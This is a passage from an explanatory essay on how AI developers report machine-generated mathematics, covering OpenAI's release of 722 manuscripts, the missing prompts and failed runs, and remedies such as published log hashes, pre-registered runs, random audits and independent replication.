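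Eight days later, after a survey that drew over 600 replies, AGMAI published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The paper opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Since companies are doing it anyway, the group recommends that for each result they publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost and a chain of thought, which may be a summary. It also strongly encourages them to release the model's original output. The results should go into a repository that no AI company controls and that records later changes. A company that releases many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems, and how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve.

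OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October. It says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on the group's advice, and it did follow part of it. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the release included statistics on how many problems OpenAI had attempted, an average computing cost, and computer-checkable versions of many proofs. OpenAI will also keep earlier versions public when it corrects a paper, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

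OpenAI disclosed much less about how the model had worked. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI supplied abridged summaries of the reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families of related results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company withheld its prompts and the computing time for individual problems. The files are in OpenAI's own GitHub repository, although the company says it is exploring community-hosted alternatives.

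The statistics on attempts were still an improvement on OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, which OpenAI described as "a selection of ten results". Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success. He also noted that it had a model write an account of how each proof came together, based on reasoning that OpenAI didn't publish.

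For the October release, readers know that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, but they can't get a success rate by dividing the 372 families by that number, because a family can contain several results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. It also says the advisory group has not endorsed the findings, whereas Engadget described them as confirmed by the group.

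OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. That describes only the runs that produced the papers, and OpenAI could have given the model the same prompts many times. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

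Someone who followed all the recommendations could still have chosen which run to publish. The group asks how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, but a reader would also need to know how many times it tried the problems it solved. The time and cost figures would show this only if they included the failed attempts.

### Ways to show that no runs are missing

The easiest remedy is for the developer to state how many problems and runs there were, how it chose which to publish, and what made it stop. In the example of the 20 tries, whether readers have that information determines whether they estimate 92% or 61%. A table with one line per run is better because readers can do their own calculations, as with Naskręcki's averages, though they have to trust the developer to list every run.

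A developer can make later changes to a log detectable by publishing a hash of it. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing even a comma in the file gives a different string. The developer can publish the string on the day of the run, keep the log secret for a year, and then release it. Anyone can then apply the same function to the log and check that the strings match.

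A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the log since the hash was recorded. The developer could still have edited the log before hashing it, or waited for a good run and hashed only that one. To prevent selective hashing, the developer would have to register and number each run before it starts, so that a missing log would leave a gap. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason. Even then, a developer with its own computers could make practice runs without registering them.

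An outside organization could hold the registered logs and check them against billing records. This would work best for researchers who pay to use someone else's model, since the company that runs the model knows how often they used it. For a developer's internal runs, an auditor would need access to the developer's computing records.

It also matters who chooses the logs that outsiders see. OpenAI chose them for Epoch AI's study. An auditor could instead draw a random sample, which wouldn't have to be very large. If 5% of the logs in a large archive contained a false claim of success, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 92% of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognize the claim as false.

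Independent tests can prevent selective publication. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a research-level challenge written by leading experts, and shared its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Because outsiders had set the problems, readers would have noticed if OpenAI had left out the ones its model did poorly on. But OpenAI ran the model itself, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had tried each problem several times. Organizers can remove that uncertainty by running the models themselves, fixing the number of tries in advance and keeping every log.

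Sutherland asks for replication, which doesn't require anyone to trust the old logs. Other researchers can run the model 20 times on the same problem and count the successes. But they need the original version of the model, because a newer one might have learned the published solution in training, and they have to keep it off the internet, where it could look the solution up.

### The case against publishing everything

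Logs can contain private information. The treasurer's log includes a refund to someone in her club, and a log from a hospital or law firm could be far more sensitive. Removing names abridges the log, but it does little harm if the editor marks each cut and states the reason.

Security is a harder problem because failed attempts can also be dangerous to publish. An agent testing a company's network may note several weaknesses before it exploits one, and publishing the complete log would reveal them all. An outside auditor could read such a log in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

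Companies also worry that competitors will train models on the logs, and failures may be especially valuable for this. *The Last Human-Written Paper* describes every recorded rejection and revision as something a model could learn from about what good research looks like. Publishing failed attempts could therefore help competitors more than publishing a finished proof.

Storing text costs little, but preparing it for release and reading it can take a lot of work. Naskręcki's ten unsuccessful transcripts total 26,128 lines. At that average length, one log for each of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 problems would come to more than ten million lines. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that human experts may not be able to follow such verbose logs, and that relying mainly on records written for agents could hinder human oversight.

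These objections apply much less to publishing a list of runs and their outcomes. Such a list might embarrass a company whose famous result took hundreds of tries, but it needn't reveal private data, network weaknesses or a chain of thought that rivals could copy. Naskręcki's report gives the outcome of all eleven runs and the steps each one reached, with the mathematics removed to keep the problem secret, and Epoch AI approved it for publication.
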